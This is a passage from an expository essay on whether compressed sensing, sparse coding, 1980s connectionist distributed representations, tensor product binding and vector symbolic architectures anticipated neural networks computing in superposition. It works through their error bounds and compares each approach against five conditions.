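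So the theory of storage and the idea that a network might use it both came before the toy models of 2022. Those models added evidence that ordinary training finds such codes, even when the only decoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU.

### Learning the directions

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. Sparse coding has to learn them from examples. Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 study of natural images is the classic case. They modeled an image as a weighted sum of patterns,

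image = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₘφₘ + noise,

in which most of the weights aᵢ are zero. Rozell, in *Dimensionality reduction and efficient coding*, presents this as a question that vision has to answer: of all the possible causes of a scene, which few are present now? A set with more patterns than pixels is called overcomplete.

Classic algorithms alternate between two steps.

1. Keep the patterns fixed and find weights for each image that make the squared error small while also keeping the sum of the absolute weights small.
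2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

The patterns learned from natural images look like short edges at particular places and angles, much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

Neuroscientists usually assume that each neuron holds one weight aᵢ, so each feature has its own neuron, few neurons are active at a time, and the image is the compressed version. In the superposition hypothesis, the neurons hold the sum, and the network has no separate number for each weight. Elhage and colleagues point out this reversal. It matters for computation because a brain area with an overcomplete sparse code already has a neuron for each feature and has less need to share neurons between features.

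The division is less strict than this suggests. The review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* argues that many neuronal responses fit a scheme that combines sparsity with dimensionality reduction, including responses in associative areas where the code represents several variables jointly. But this is still a theory of neural representation, and sharing neurons between variables does not by itself make those neurons compute more functions.

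Researchers had also used sparse coding to rewrite dense word vectors as sparse combinations of meaningful directions, which is the kind of decomposition the superposition hypothesis needs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists a series of these attempts. In one from 2012, people judged whether the words grouped under a dimension belonged together, and precision rose from about 46% for the dense vectors to about 92% for the sparse ones. Later, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector of a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. Elhage and colleagues call this the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks.

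All of this work recovers features from a compressed code so that a person or another program can use them. When a neural network does the recovery, it usually computes a separate number for each of the m features and applies a nonlinear function to each number. Its output layer therefore has at least m neurons, which removes the compression that computation in superposition is supposed to preserve.

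### Processing signals without recovering them

Recovering the signal is often unnecessary. For example, a receiver that monitors a wide band of radio frequencies may only need to know whether a certain transmitter is on. Davenport and colleagues therefore proposed working directly on the measurements, and studied detection, classification, estimation and filtering.

Estimation shows most clearly why this works. Suppose we have only y = Φx and want a linear function of the original signal, ℓ · x, such as the average of its entries. The estimate is (Φℓ) · y, the dot product of the compressed ℓ with the compressed x. Its accuracy follows from the fact that lengths determine dot products:

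4(Φℓ) · (Φx) = ‖Φ(ℓ + x)‖² − ‖Φ(ℓ − x)‖².

If ℓ and x have length 1 and dot product c, the squared lengths of ℓ + x and ℓ − x before compression are 2 + 2c and 2 − 2c. Compression multiplies each by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, so the right side is at most (1 + δ)(2 + 2c) − (1 − δ)(2 − 2c) = 4c + 4δ. By the same reasoning, it is at least 4c − 4δ. Dividing by 4 shows that the estimate is within δ of c. For vectors of other lengths, the error is at most δ‖ℓ‖‖x‖.

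If ℓ picks out a single entry of x, the estimate is the dot product of y with that feature's direction. This is the standard readout for features in superposition, and the error is the interference. Davenport and colleagues also explain why the error can't shrink to zero along with the quantity being estimated. If it did, reading each entry in turn would immediately reveal which entries of a sparse signal are nonzero.

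A detector decides whether the measurements contain a known pattern u, which doesn't have to be sparse, or only noise. It computes one linear function of y and compares it with a threshold. If the noise enters before compression, the signal gets weaker relative to the noise by a factor of about √(d/m). Suppose u is ten times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in a single entry, and the false alarm rate is 10%. The formula then gives a detection rate of about 97% with a tenth as many measurements as entries, and about 83% with a twentieth.

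Classification chooses among R known patterns by finding the one whose compressed version is closest to y. If the patterns are at least D apart and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong choice is at most

((R − 1)/2) · exp(−D²(1 − δ)d/(8σ²m)).

There can therefore be more patterns than measurements. With 10,000 patterns, m = 10,000, d = 1,000, D = 40σ and δ = 0.3, the bound is below 0.5%.

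The 1,000 measurements are linear, so this is not yet an example of 1,000 neurons computing 10,000 functions. Choosing the closest pattern requires a comparison for each candidate, and a simple network for this would have 10,000 output units. The task also assumes that only one pattern is present at a time, so it is more like looking up an item in a list than combining several active features.

Filtering is the only one of the four tasks whose result is still compressed. Suppose the signal contains interference from a known source, such as a television station on a fixed frequency. The possible interfering signals form a subspace, and compression maps it to a subspace of the measurements. Projecting y onto the directions at right angles to that subspace removes the interference. If the wanted signal was at right angles to the interference before compression, the projection approximately preserves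 its length, with δ increasing to at most δ/(1 − δ). A δ of 0.1 rises to at most about 0.11, so the result can be processed further. But the operation is a single matrix multiplication.

### Learning from compressed data

In 2009, Robert Calderbank, Sina Jafarpour and Robert Schapire showed that one can also learn from compressed data, which they called compressed learning. A support vector machine (a standard method for fitting a linear classifier) trained on the measurements of sparse signals is very likely to be nearly as accurate as the best linear classifier on the original signals.

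Preserved dot products explain this result too. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, so its score for a new signal x is

c₁(x₁ · x) + c₂(x₂ · x) + ….

The score depends on the signals only through their dot products. Replacing each signal with its measurements changes these dot products slightly, so a classifier that separates the classes by a wide enough margin still works.

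A linear classifier can compute the AND of two features by testing whether x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. Suppose a code has δ = 0.2 and three features are active. The function x₁ + x₂ corresponds to a vector ℓ of length √2, and x has length √3, so the estimate of the sum from the code is off by at most 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49. The correct sum is 2 when both features are active and at most 1 otherwise, so the test is always right. The same is true for every pair, so linear classifiers can compute all 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features from a code that only stores the features.

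But each of these ANDs needs its own nonlinear unit to apply a threshold, so computing them all takes 499,500 units. A U-AND layer applies its nonlinearities before the readouts and shares them among the pairs. A later layer can then add up several ANDs with a linear map, for instance to count how many are true. With storage alone, that layer would first have to compute each AND separately.

Compressed learning offers even less for functions that no linear classifier can compute, such as exclusive or. Every linear threshold gets exclusive or wrong on at least one of the four combinations of two features. The theorem guarantees only that the compressed classifier will be nearly as good as a linear classifier on the uncompressed data, which already makes this error.

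One can instead apply nonlinear functions before compression. *Compressed Least-Squares Regression* analyzes fitting a function from a very high-dimensional family after a random projection to far fewer dimensions. With K training examples, projecting to about √K dimensions gives an estimation error of order 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, that means about 100 dimensions and an error of order 0.01. The original coordinates can be complicated functions of the data, but something has to compute them before the projection. The method then fits a linear combination of the compressed coordinates.

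The next table compares these methods with the five conditions.

| Method | More nonlinear functions than neurons | Several features active | Inputs and outputs compressed | Chainable | Found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and classification | No, one threshold or comparison each | No, one known pattern at a time | Inputs only | No | No |
| Linear estimation | No, only linear functions | Yes | Inputs only | No | No |
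| Filtering | No, only linear functions | Yes | Yes | Yes, while δ stays small | No |
| Compressed learning | No, one threshold per classifier | Yes | Inputs only | No | The classifier, but not the code |

Later work filled in part of the last column. *Compressed Learning* (Adler, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2016) trained the measurement matrix and a nonlinear classifier together as one deep network. This network applies shared nonlinear neurons to compressed data, but its task is to infer something about the signal, typically one label out of a few. A network with many neurons and few outputs gives no reason to think that it computes more functions than it has neurons.

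### The missing nonlinearity

A small change to the standard setup would have produced something very close to U-AND. Suppose the entries of Φ are randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, the features are 0 or 1, and a layer of d neurons squares the measurements. The square of measurement t is

yₜ² = Σᵢ φₜᵢ²xᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ φₜᵢφₜⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The second sum contains the product of every pair of features, which is their AND when the features are 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues' readout for random ReLU layers works here too. It adds the squares of the measurements where the entries for features k and l have the same sign, subtracts the other squares, and divides the result by 2. If both features are active, their product contributes exactly 1, and the other terms mostly cancel.

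With 10,000 features, 1,000 measurements and three features active, the typical readout error is about 0.07. The 1,000 squaring neurons therefore make nearly 50 million ANDs readable, and they receive the features in compressed form. This would meet the first two conditions and the input part of the third. Everything it uses was available in 2010 except the idea of squaring the measurements for this purpose.

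Davenport and colleagues had little reason to try sharing nonlinear units between outputs. Someone using a radio receiver asks a few questions about each signal and can use a separate threshold for each answer. Sharing helps only when many results are needed at once, as when a layer in the middle of a network prepares inputs for the next layer. The mathematics of compressed sensing carries over easily to computation in superposition, where proofs rely on the same kind of near-orthogonality. But neither the four tasks nor compressed learning covers how many nonlinear functions a fixed number of units can compute.

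### Compression for transmission

This question may not matter much if networks compute in an uncompressed code and compress only to communicate. Elhage and colleagues describe a hypothesis from neuroscience in which a brain area computes with sparse representations, then compresses the results to send them to another area through a small number of axons, the long fibers that connect neurons.

The idea fits the anatomy of the retina, where light-sensitive cells pass their signals to far fewer ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. If 100 of a million neurons in one area are active, the compressed sensing formula s log(m/s) gives about 920, so a few thousand fibers could be enough to transmit the pattern through such a channel. Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky's 2012 review, *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis*,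 discusses such mathematics both as a tool for neuroscientists and as a way to understand how neural systems handle high-dimensional data.

On this hypothesis, superposition is a property of the channel. The receiving area expands the message, so each nonlinear function can have its own neurons. A network like this could handle several active features at once and exchange compressed messages, but it would fail the first condition because it would have at least one neuron for every nonlinear function. If an artificial network worked this way, the narrow parts that carry information between layers should mix many features, while the neurons that compute should mostly respond to one feature each. The many polysemantic neurons in language models don't fit this prediction well, though as shown earlier, a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

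Elhage and colleagues respond to the hypothesis with their absolute-value experiment, in which a network did useful computation while its features shared neurons. They conclude that any neural code could be compressed to some degree, and that a brain area might not need to expand its inputs into a fully sparse code before using them. The first conclusion is reasonable as a claim about what is possible. The second goes further than the experiment supports, because every feature had its own input and the network never received a compressed code that it might have needed to expand.

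Hänni and colleagues' U-AND layer gives a better answer because it can read its features from a compressed vector without ever having a neuron for each one. This removes the main reason for thinking that expansion must come first, but it doesn't show that brains or trained networks avoid expansion.

Whether a network should avoid computing in superposition depends on the resources its neurons use. A brain uses energy when neurons fire, and neuroscientists often cite this as a reason for sparse codes. A large population of mostly silent neurons may take few resources to run, while long axons take many. A standard artificial layer does the same arithmetic for every neuron, active or not, so silent neurons waste computation and sharing neurons among features saves it. Elhage and colleagues argue that if a model needed computation only for active neurons, one could split each shared neuron into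 dedicated ones with no extra computation and less interference, and superposition would probably no longer be the best solution. The transmission hypothesis could therefore be right about brains even if artificial networks compute in superposition.

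## Did theories of distributed representation already say this?

Unlike the signal-processing literature, the connectionists of the 1980s, who modeled thought with networks of simple units, used nonlinear units that several functions share. Their best-known account of distributed representation includes a calculation in which one layer handles several times as many words as it has units. But that network handles only one word at a time, and the later debate about superposition was mostly about how networks store knowledge.

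### Coarse coding

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrast local representations, where each item has its own unit, with distributed ones, where each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Their main argument for distributed representations is that they get more information out of the same number of units.

Suppose 1,000 on-off units have to encode the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. A local scheme divides the square into 1,000 cells, one per unit, which gives about 32 distinguishable positions along each side. Coarse coding gives each unit a large circular zone, placed at random and overlapping with many others, and the unit is on whenever the dot is inside its zone. The pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. If each zone has a radius of 0.1, a straight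 line across the square passes through the roughly 200 zones whose centers lie within 0.1 of it, so it crosses about 400 edges. The coarse units therefore distinguish about 400 positions along the line, compared with about 32 for the local units, although each coarse unit alone locates the dot only roughly.

In general, for n units with zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the accuracy is proportional to

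n rᵏ⁻¹.

Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. The gain comes from using each unit more often. A local unit is on for one position in 1,000 and carries about 0.01 bits of information, while a coarse unit with radius 0.1 is on about 3% of the time and carries about 0.2 bits.

The gain disappears when many dots are present at once. With three dots, about 9% of the coarse units are on, and the active zones usually form three separate clusters. With 50 dots, about 80% of the units are on, and many different arrangements of dots produce nearly the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the zones should be about as wide as the distance between dots that are present together. They conclude that coarse coding works only if features are sparse, the condition the superposition hypothesis also relies on.

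They then turn from storage to computation, writing that there is "no point using coarse coding if the features have to be recoded" into finely tuned units before they can affect anything else. This is close to the later idea that a network should compute on its features without decompressing them. But they assume that the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its active units. Neighboring dots have similar patterns, so under this assumption they also have similar effects, and coarse coding is useful only where the right response to a dot is the average of the right responses to its neighbors. This is usually the case for positions in space, but usually not for words.

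### Fewer units than words

A sum of separate effects also can't detect combinations. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. If each letter has its own unit, no set of connections from these units to a single decision unit can separate the words from the non-words, because each letter occurs equally often in the two groups. Adding nonlinear units for pairs of letters, here "wi" and "le", solves the problem.

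Hinton and colleagues show that a network can produce a word's meaning from its spelling using units shared between words. Giving each word its own unit is the obvious choice for a larger vocabulary, and it seems especially hard to avoid in this task because similarly spelled words usually have unrelated meanings.

1. Input units represent which letter is in each position.
2. Each unit in the middle layer comes on for a whole set of words, for example all the words that start with a certain pair of letters. Any set will do if a simple test on the letters can pick it out.
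3. Each of these word-set units sends input to every sememe (a component of meaning, such as "animal") that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set.
4. A sememe unit comes on only if all the active word-set units send it input.

All the correct sememes come on, because every active set contains the word itself. The only possible errors are false positives. Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning contains a given sememe, w the number of words in each set and u the number of word-set units that each word activates. If the sememe is not part of the word's meaning, an active unit still supports it when at least one of the other w − 1 words in its set has it. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1), so the probability that all u units support the sememe is

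f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]ᵘ.

If there are N words, each in u sets, and each unit covers w words, the layer has Nu/w units, or one for every w/u words. The following table applies the formula with p = 0.01 and u = 10. The last column accounts for a word lacking about 99 sememes for each one it has.

| Words per set | Words per unit | Probability of a given false sememe | False sememes per correct one |
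|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.000000025 | 0.0000025 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.000013 | 0.0013 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| 160 | 16 | 0.10 | 10 |

Hinton and colleagues point out that the error can be negligible even with considerably fewer units than words. Eight words per unit is probably too many, because it produces about one false sememe for every four correct ones. But with four words per unit, 250 units serve 1,000 words almost without error. As with coarse coding, the low error depends on sparsity. If each sememe occurred in a tenth of all words instead of a hundredth, the probability of a false sememe at four words per unit would be about 0.85.

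The U-AND readouts described earlier average over shared neurons, while a sememe unit requires its inputs to be unanimous. Averaging would not be enough here because, at eight words per unit, an absent sememe receives input from about 5.5 of the ten active units, so the average would be 0.55 when the correct answer is 0. With unanimity, the probability that an absent sememe comes on by accident falls exponentially with the number of active units. However, a single missing connection can keep a correct sememe off. If 5% of the connections were missing, only about 60% of the correct sememes would receive all ten inputs. Hinton and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to allow for this. With a threshold of nine out of ten, about 91% of the correct sememes would come on, and at four words per unit the probability of a given false one coming on would still be below 1 in 3,000.

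Whether this counts as computing more functions than there are neurons depends on which functions one counts. Each sememe has its own threshold unit, so the network does not compute more sememes than it has neurons. But recognizing a word is also a nonlinear function, the AND of its letters. Suppose a linear readout detects each word by averaging its ten word-set units. The average is 1 when the word is present. With 1,000 words on 250 units, any other word activates about 0.4 of those ten units on average, which gives a typical reading of 0.04. Linear readouts could therefore recover 1,000 ANDs from 250 nonlinear units. Hinton and colleagues do not describe their layer this way, and the estimate assumes that the sets overlap more or less at random, which is optimistic for sets based on spelling. Still, their calculation shows how far the nonlinear units in a layer can be shared.

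A recent essay on handcrafted models, *Computation in superposition*, uses a similar task, in which a network has to recognize valid pairs of first and last names. In both tasks, a network has to recognize an arbitrary list of combinations with shared units, so anyone who accepts the essay's task as an example of computation in superposition has some reason to accept the 1986 calculation too.

### What the trained network showed

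Hinton and colleagues also trained a small version with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. It learned 20 three-letter strings with randomly chosen meanings, and after long training it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. The code it learned was distributed, with each word using many word-set units and each unit serving many words. But with 20 word-set units, each of the 20 words could have had its own, so this network is not evidence that training finds the saving in units that the formula allows.

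The damage tests are more informative. Removing a single word-set unit usually made several words slightly less reliable, whereas removing a unit from a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. Connectionists in the 1980s were already using this switching-off test, which is suggested above for language models.

In 83 of those errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word, because connections among the sememe units pushed any pattern toward the nearest familiar meaning. This clean-up is a form of error correction, but unlike the rounding layers of Hänni and colleagues, it treats the whole pattern as one word's meaning. For an ambiguous word such as "bank", the connections strengthen one meaning and suppress the other. Such a network would also tend to suppress one of two words that were both present.

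### When several patterns are active

The word-set network could not handle two words at once, even without the clean-up. If "cat" and "dog" activate the same letter units together, the first position contains both "c" and "d", the second both "a" and "o", and the third both "t" and "g". Eight strings then fit the input, including "cot" and "dag".

Giving each word its own letter units would remove this ambiguity but expose another problem. The two words together would activate about 20 word-set units, and the unanimity rule would require all 20 to support a sememe. A sememe that belongs to only one of the words would almost never get that support, so the output would contain little more than what cats and dogs have in common. A fixed threshold of ten inputs would let both meanings through. With four words per unit, it would also let through nearly four false sememes for each correct one,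 but with two words per unit, it would let through only about one for every 24 correct ones. So such a layer could have handled two words at once with half as many units as words, but Hinton and colleagues did not consider this case.

The general problem is known as the superposition catastrophe. When two patterns are active over the same units, they combine into a new pattern, and any pattern can be divided into two parts in endless ways. Gaskell's *Parallel Activation of Distributed Concepts* (1996) has the subtitle "Who put the P in the PDP?", where PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the connectionists' name for their approach. If only one pattern can be active at a time, the processing is much less parallel than the name suggests.

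Hinton and colleagues' answer is mainly to keep patterns apart. To represent that chimpanzees like onions, their network uses one group of units for the agent and another for the thing liked, so the two patterns never mix. They also describe combining each item with its role in a single pattern and adding the combined patterns together, an idea Smolensky later developed mathematically. They accept that a network might represent only one structure at a time, and note that people also seem to process very few structures of the same kind at once.

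Sparsity offers a different answer, because the ambiguity is much less serious when the parts have to come from a fixed list and only a few are active. The Bloom filter described earlier works for this reason, but it fails when too many items are active. For example, if each of 10,000 items is assigned ten random units out of 1,000 and 100 items are active, about 63% of the units are on, and about 100 absent items seem present in addition to the 100 active ones. The catastrophe thus depends on how many items are active relative to the size of the network.

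The same pressure affects what networks learn in training. *Superposition Catastrophe*, a set of reading notes on a 2014 paper by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, describes a recurrent network with a vocabulary of 30 words. Its hidden units learned to respond selectively to particular items when combinations of words could be ambiguous, but not when the letter code ruled out ambiguity. With only 30 words, even a few at once make a fairly dense input, so this result fits the absolute-value experiment by Elhage and colleagues, where features shared neurons only once they were sparse.

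Sparsity doesn't solve every problem with combinations. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks how a network can represent a yellow triangle and a blue circle at the same time. If the code consists of separate features for yellow, blue, triangle and circle, all four are active, as they would be for a blue triangle and a yellow circle. The two scenes have the same code even if the feature directions are at right angles and don't interfere. A later U-AND layer can't separate them, because its outputs for all four combinations of color and shape would be active. The network has to compute the combinations earlier, while the objects are still represented separately, for example by location.

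### Composition and superposition

Colored shapes are also the standard example for comparing different kinds of distributed code. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used them to illustrate four codes that run from fully local to highly distributed. Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023), that the four codes combine two strategies, which he calls composition and superposition, rather than lying on a single scale.

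Composition means describing an object by several independent features, such as its color and its shape. Superposition here means giving overlapping codes to more items than there are neurons. Four colors and four shapes make 16 possible objects, for which the codes compare as follows.

| Thorpe's term | How it works | Neurons for 16 objects | Olah's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One neuron for each colored shape | 16 | Neither strategy |
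| Semi-local | One neuron for each color and each shape | 8 | Composition |
| Semi-distributed | Each color and each shape is a combination of neurons | Fewer than 8 | Both |
| Highly distributed | Each colored shape is an arbitrary pattern over all the neurons | 4 | Superposition |

The highly distributed code uses all 16 patterns of its four neurons, so it is fully subject to the catastrophe. If a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, showing both together turns on three neurons and gives 0111, the code for a third object.

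Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same limited number of states. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 states. If features can combine freely, that is enough for ten features, which have 1,024 combinations. If at most one feature is present at a time, it is enough for 1,023. Sparse features fall in between. If at most three are active at once, 18 features fit, since they have 988 combinations. This count only shows that each combination can have its own state. It doesn't measure how easily a later neuron could read that state.

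Olah's general answer to the superposition catastrophe is therefore that features can both combine and overlap, as long as only a few are active. He writes in his note that he and his colleagues "don't mean to make any claim of novelty" for the distinction. He adds that earlier researchers may well have noticed it and that his group would welcome references. Hinton and colleagues had at least part of it in 1986, in their rule about the size of zones and the spacing of dots.

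The note also considers what a single neuron can select with a linear function. It can select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles if it reads the local code, but not if it reads the semi-local code, for the same reason that single letters don't separate "wig" and "leg" from "weg" and "lig". A more compact code can therefore require further nonlinear computation. But Olah doesn't ask how many such functions a given number of shared neurons could compute. He is writing about how networks represent things, and his modesty about novelty concerns that subject, so it isn't evidence for or against a precursor of computation in superposition.

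Olah's view is also closer to that of Hinton and colleagues than summaries of the older work can suggest. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a page from an interpretability course, attributes to Hinton and colleagues the view that the cooperation between neurons is essentially irreducible. If that were their whole position, it would conflict with the superposition hypothesis, which says that a distributed code can be separated into features. But in the word-set calculation, each unit stands for a definite set of words, and the overlap of the active sets can identify a word.

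### Superposition as the essence of distribution

Philosophers soon took up the word "superposition" to try to say what all distributed representations have in common. Tim van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defines the essence of distribution as semantic superposition, or "multiple contents represented over the same space". A single state of the network then represents many things at once. This definition described storage in superposition in general terms more than 30 years before the toy models.

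Van Gelder applied the idea both to active patterns and to stored knowledge. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes a 1991 essay in which he includes "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". This comes closer to computation, since an association maps an input to an output. But a network can store many associations while computing only one function. For example, a network that sorts 1,000 photographs into cats and dogs has 1,000 associations in its weights and computes one function. A single matrix can also hold many associations without any nonlinear units. So a network can satisfy van Gelder's definition and still compute fewer nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

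Van Gelder's definition is also very broad. LibreTexts objects that it covers some traditional symbolic models, in which several concepts share the same features, and notes that superposition comes in degrees. Van Gelder seems to have had doubts later too. His encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, suggests that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to the resources that represent them.

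Andy Clark used superposition to defend connectionism against a critic, Marinov, who saw too little difference between connectionist networks and traditional programs that learn from examples. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Clark concedes that such programs can also break concepts down into small features and learn statistically. He argues that connectionism is distinctive because a network creates many distributed representations and superposes them. He looks for the effects of this superposition "outside the domain of immediate problem solving", in how a network behaves during learning and how later training changes what it has already learned.

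The chimpanzee example shows the kind of effect Clark means. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes weights that also affect its pattern for gorillas, so it becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. Hinton and colleagues call this generalization when it helps and interference when the items are unrelated. Clark's thesis is therefore about stored knowledge, and he deliberately looks beyond the function that a trained network computes. A claim about computation in superposition has to describe that function.

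One could object that this distinction makes little sense for a neural network. A conventional program retrieves stored data and then processes it, but a network uses the same weights for both. Clark himself wrote in *Associative Engines* of "the deep interpenetration of knowledge and processing" (quoted in Stich 1994, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*). If knowledge and processing can't be separated, superposing the knowledge also superposes the processing.

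This is true, but it shows only that networks with shared weights also share some of their processing, which holds for nearly any network, including one with far more neurons than functions. The modern claim is about how many nonlinear functions a given number of neurons can compute, and neither Clark's argument nor van Gelder's definition depends on that number. Of the sources in this tradition, only Hinton and colleagues' formula relates the number of shared units to the error they cause.

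### The tradition against the five conditions

The philosophical definitions don't require any of the five conditions, and Thorpe's codes are only ways of representing objects, which leaves the two proposals from 1986 to consider.

| Proposal | More nonlinear functions than neurons | Several features active | Inputs and outputs compressed | Chainable | Found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
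| Coarse coding of positions | No, nearby positions have nearly the same effects | Yes, if they are far enough apart | Output only | No, the code tends to become coarser | No |
| Word-set layer, as calculated | Yes, if one counts word recognition | No, one word at a time | No, separate units for letters and sememes | No | No |
| Word-set network, as trained | Not shown, with 20 words and 20 units | No, one word at a time | No | No | Yes |

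Hinton and colleagues were aware of the problem behind the fourth condition. They note that coarse codes tend to become coarser whenever they interact, and suggest that inhibition between units could counteract this. They leave the matter to further research and give no bound on the error.

The most serious failure is the restriction to one word. Three letters are active at once, but together they always form one entry from a fixed list, so the layer only has to look up that entry. It never has to keep the results for several entries apart, which causes most of the difficulty in the later theorems. The word-set layer is therefore a partial precursor. It shares nonlinear units among more conjunctions than it has units, and it comes with an explicit error estimate. Hinton and colleagues also stated the sparsity condition under which several features can be active together, but they applied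 it to the positions of dots, not to word recognition.

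## Do tensor products and vector symbolic architectures already compute in superposition?

Hinton and colleagues mostly kept patterns apart by giving them separate groups of units. They also suggested combining each item with its role and adding up the results, which grew into two families of methods for holding structured data in a single vector: tensor products and vector symbolic architectures. Both multiply vectors, and multiplication is nonlinear when both factors can vary. In vector symbolic architectures, a single elementwise multiplication can make every pairwise AND of a compressed set of features readable, although their developers mainly used multiplication for other purposes.

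### Tensor products

Adding vectors loses their order. If each letter has its own vector, "cat" and "act" have the same sum. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky avoids this by multiplying each letter's vector by a vector for its position before adding the products. He calls the letter a filler, the position a role and the multiplication binding. He had already outlined the method in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987).

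The tensor product f ⊗ r contains the product of every entry of f with every entry of r, so 100 filler units and 100 role units need 10,000 binding units. The representation of "cat" is

c ⊗ r₁ + a ⊗ r₂ + t ⊗ r₃.

To find the first letter, one takes the dot product of the role side with r₁, which gives

c(r₁ · r₁) + a(r₂ · r₁) + t(r₃ · r₁).

If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly c. Otherwise it also contains the other letters, each in proportion to the overlap between its role and r₁. This is the same interference formula, with vectors in place of feature values.

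Some of this interference is avoidable. Suppose a two-letter string uses the roles r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Reading "ca" with r₁ gives c + 0.6a. But the vector u = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with r₁ and 0 with r₂, so reading with u gives c exactly. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as roles. Smolensky also considers strings of any length, which can have more positions than the role vectors have dimensions. The roles then overlap, so reading out one letter also picks up errors from the others. With random role vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions, two roles overlap by about 0.08 on average. If all the errors had the same sign, their total would be as large as the correct letter at about 13 bindings. Smolensky calls this estimate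 very conservative because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. With random signs, the typical total at 13 bindings is about 0.35 times as large as the correct letter. Accuracy declines gradually as the string gets longer, which he calls graceful saturation.

The binding units also compute conjunctions, as Smolensky describes. For example, if one filler unit represents "is a vowel" and one role unit represents "at the start of the word", their binding unit is active when a vowel starts the word. With one unit for each filler and each role, the binding units form the naive circuit, which has a separate unit for every AND.

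With overlapping codes, a network can represent more conjunctions than it has binding units, although Smolensky doesn't make this comparison. Suppose 1,000 fillers share 100 units and 1,000 roles share another 100. The 10,000 binding units then represent a million possible filler-role pairs. When the network binds a filler f to a role r, the readout for the pair (i, j) is (fᵢ · f)(rⱼ · r). This is 1 for the right pair, typically about 0.1 in size if only the filler or only the role is right, and about 0.01 if neither is.

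But each multiplication takes only one filler and one role. If both letters of "ca" and both positions were present at once, the result would be

(c + a) ⊗ (r₁ + r₂) = c ⊗ r₁ + c ⊗ r₂ + a ⊗ r₁ + a ⊗ r₂,

which is also the result for "ac". Smolensky's networks therefore bind the pairs one after another, or in parallel with separate filler and role units for each pair, and only then add the results. For someone representing a string, the unwanted combinations are errors, whereas U-AND calls for all of them.

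### Transforming a whole structure

Once a string is in this form, a network can transform it without first extracting the letters. A matrix T with Tr₁ = 0, Tr₂ = r₁ and Tr₃ = r₂ removes the first letter when applied to the role side of every binding. For "cat", the result is a ⊗ r₁ + t ⊗ r₂, or "at". The matrix doesn't depend on the letters, and a larger version handles longer strings. Smolensky derives similar matrices for taking the left or right branch of a tree. A single linear unbinding operation can also show whether a given symbol occurs anywhere in the tree.

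The results are in the same code as the inputs, so one operation can take another's output as its input. But the operations are linear, so they don't count as computation under the first of the five conditions, just as filtering compressed signals doesn't. They are also exact only when the roles are linearly independent, in which case there are at least as many dimensions as roles and the roles are not in superposition.

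Smolensky didn't think symbolic operations fully described what a network does. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) places connectionist models at a level between symbolic models of thought and models of real neurons. In the 1990 paper, he writes that a network processes the structures embedded in it in flexible ways that "can only be approximated by discrete symbol manipulations".

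This resembles the picture of Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network noisily simulates a larger sparse one. In both cases, an idealized description fits the actual network only approximately. Elhage and colleagues treat the departures from that description as noise, which a network with more neurons would have less of. Smolensky sees them as part of what makes networks flexible, and warns that a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be as brittle as the program.

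The larger sparse network also has a definite number of neurons, so one can ask how many of them each real neuron replaces. That question doesn't apply to a set of symbolic rules, which has no neurons. Smolensky's view is therefore a precursor of the idea that the best description of a network may be approximate, but it doesn't include the claim that superposition lets a network use fewer neurons.

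### Vector symbolic architectures

Tensor products quickly become large. Binding two vectors with 10,000 entries each gives 100 million entries, and binding the result to a third gives a trillion. Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs), whose main ideas go back to the 1990s, keep every vector the same size. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware*, review them and mostly use a version in which each basic item is a random list of +1s and −1s. It has three operations:

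- Bundling adds vectors entry by entry. The sum a + b is similar to both a and b.
- Binding multiplies vectors entry by entry. The product a ⊙ b is nearly at right angles to both a and b.
- Permutation, written ρ, shuffles the entries in a fixed way. It can mark an item's place in a sequence.

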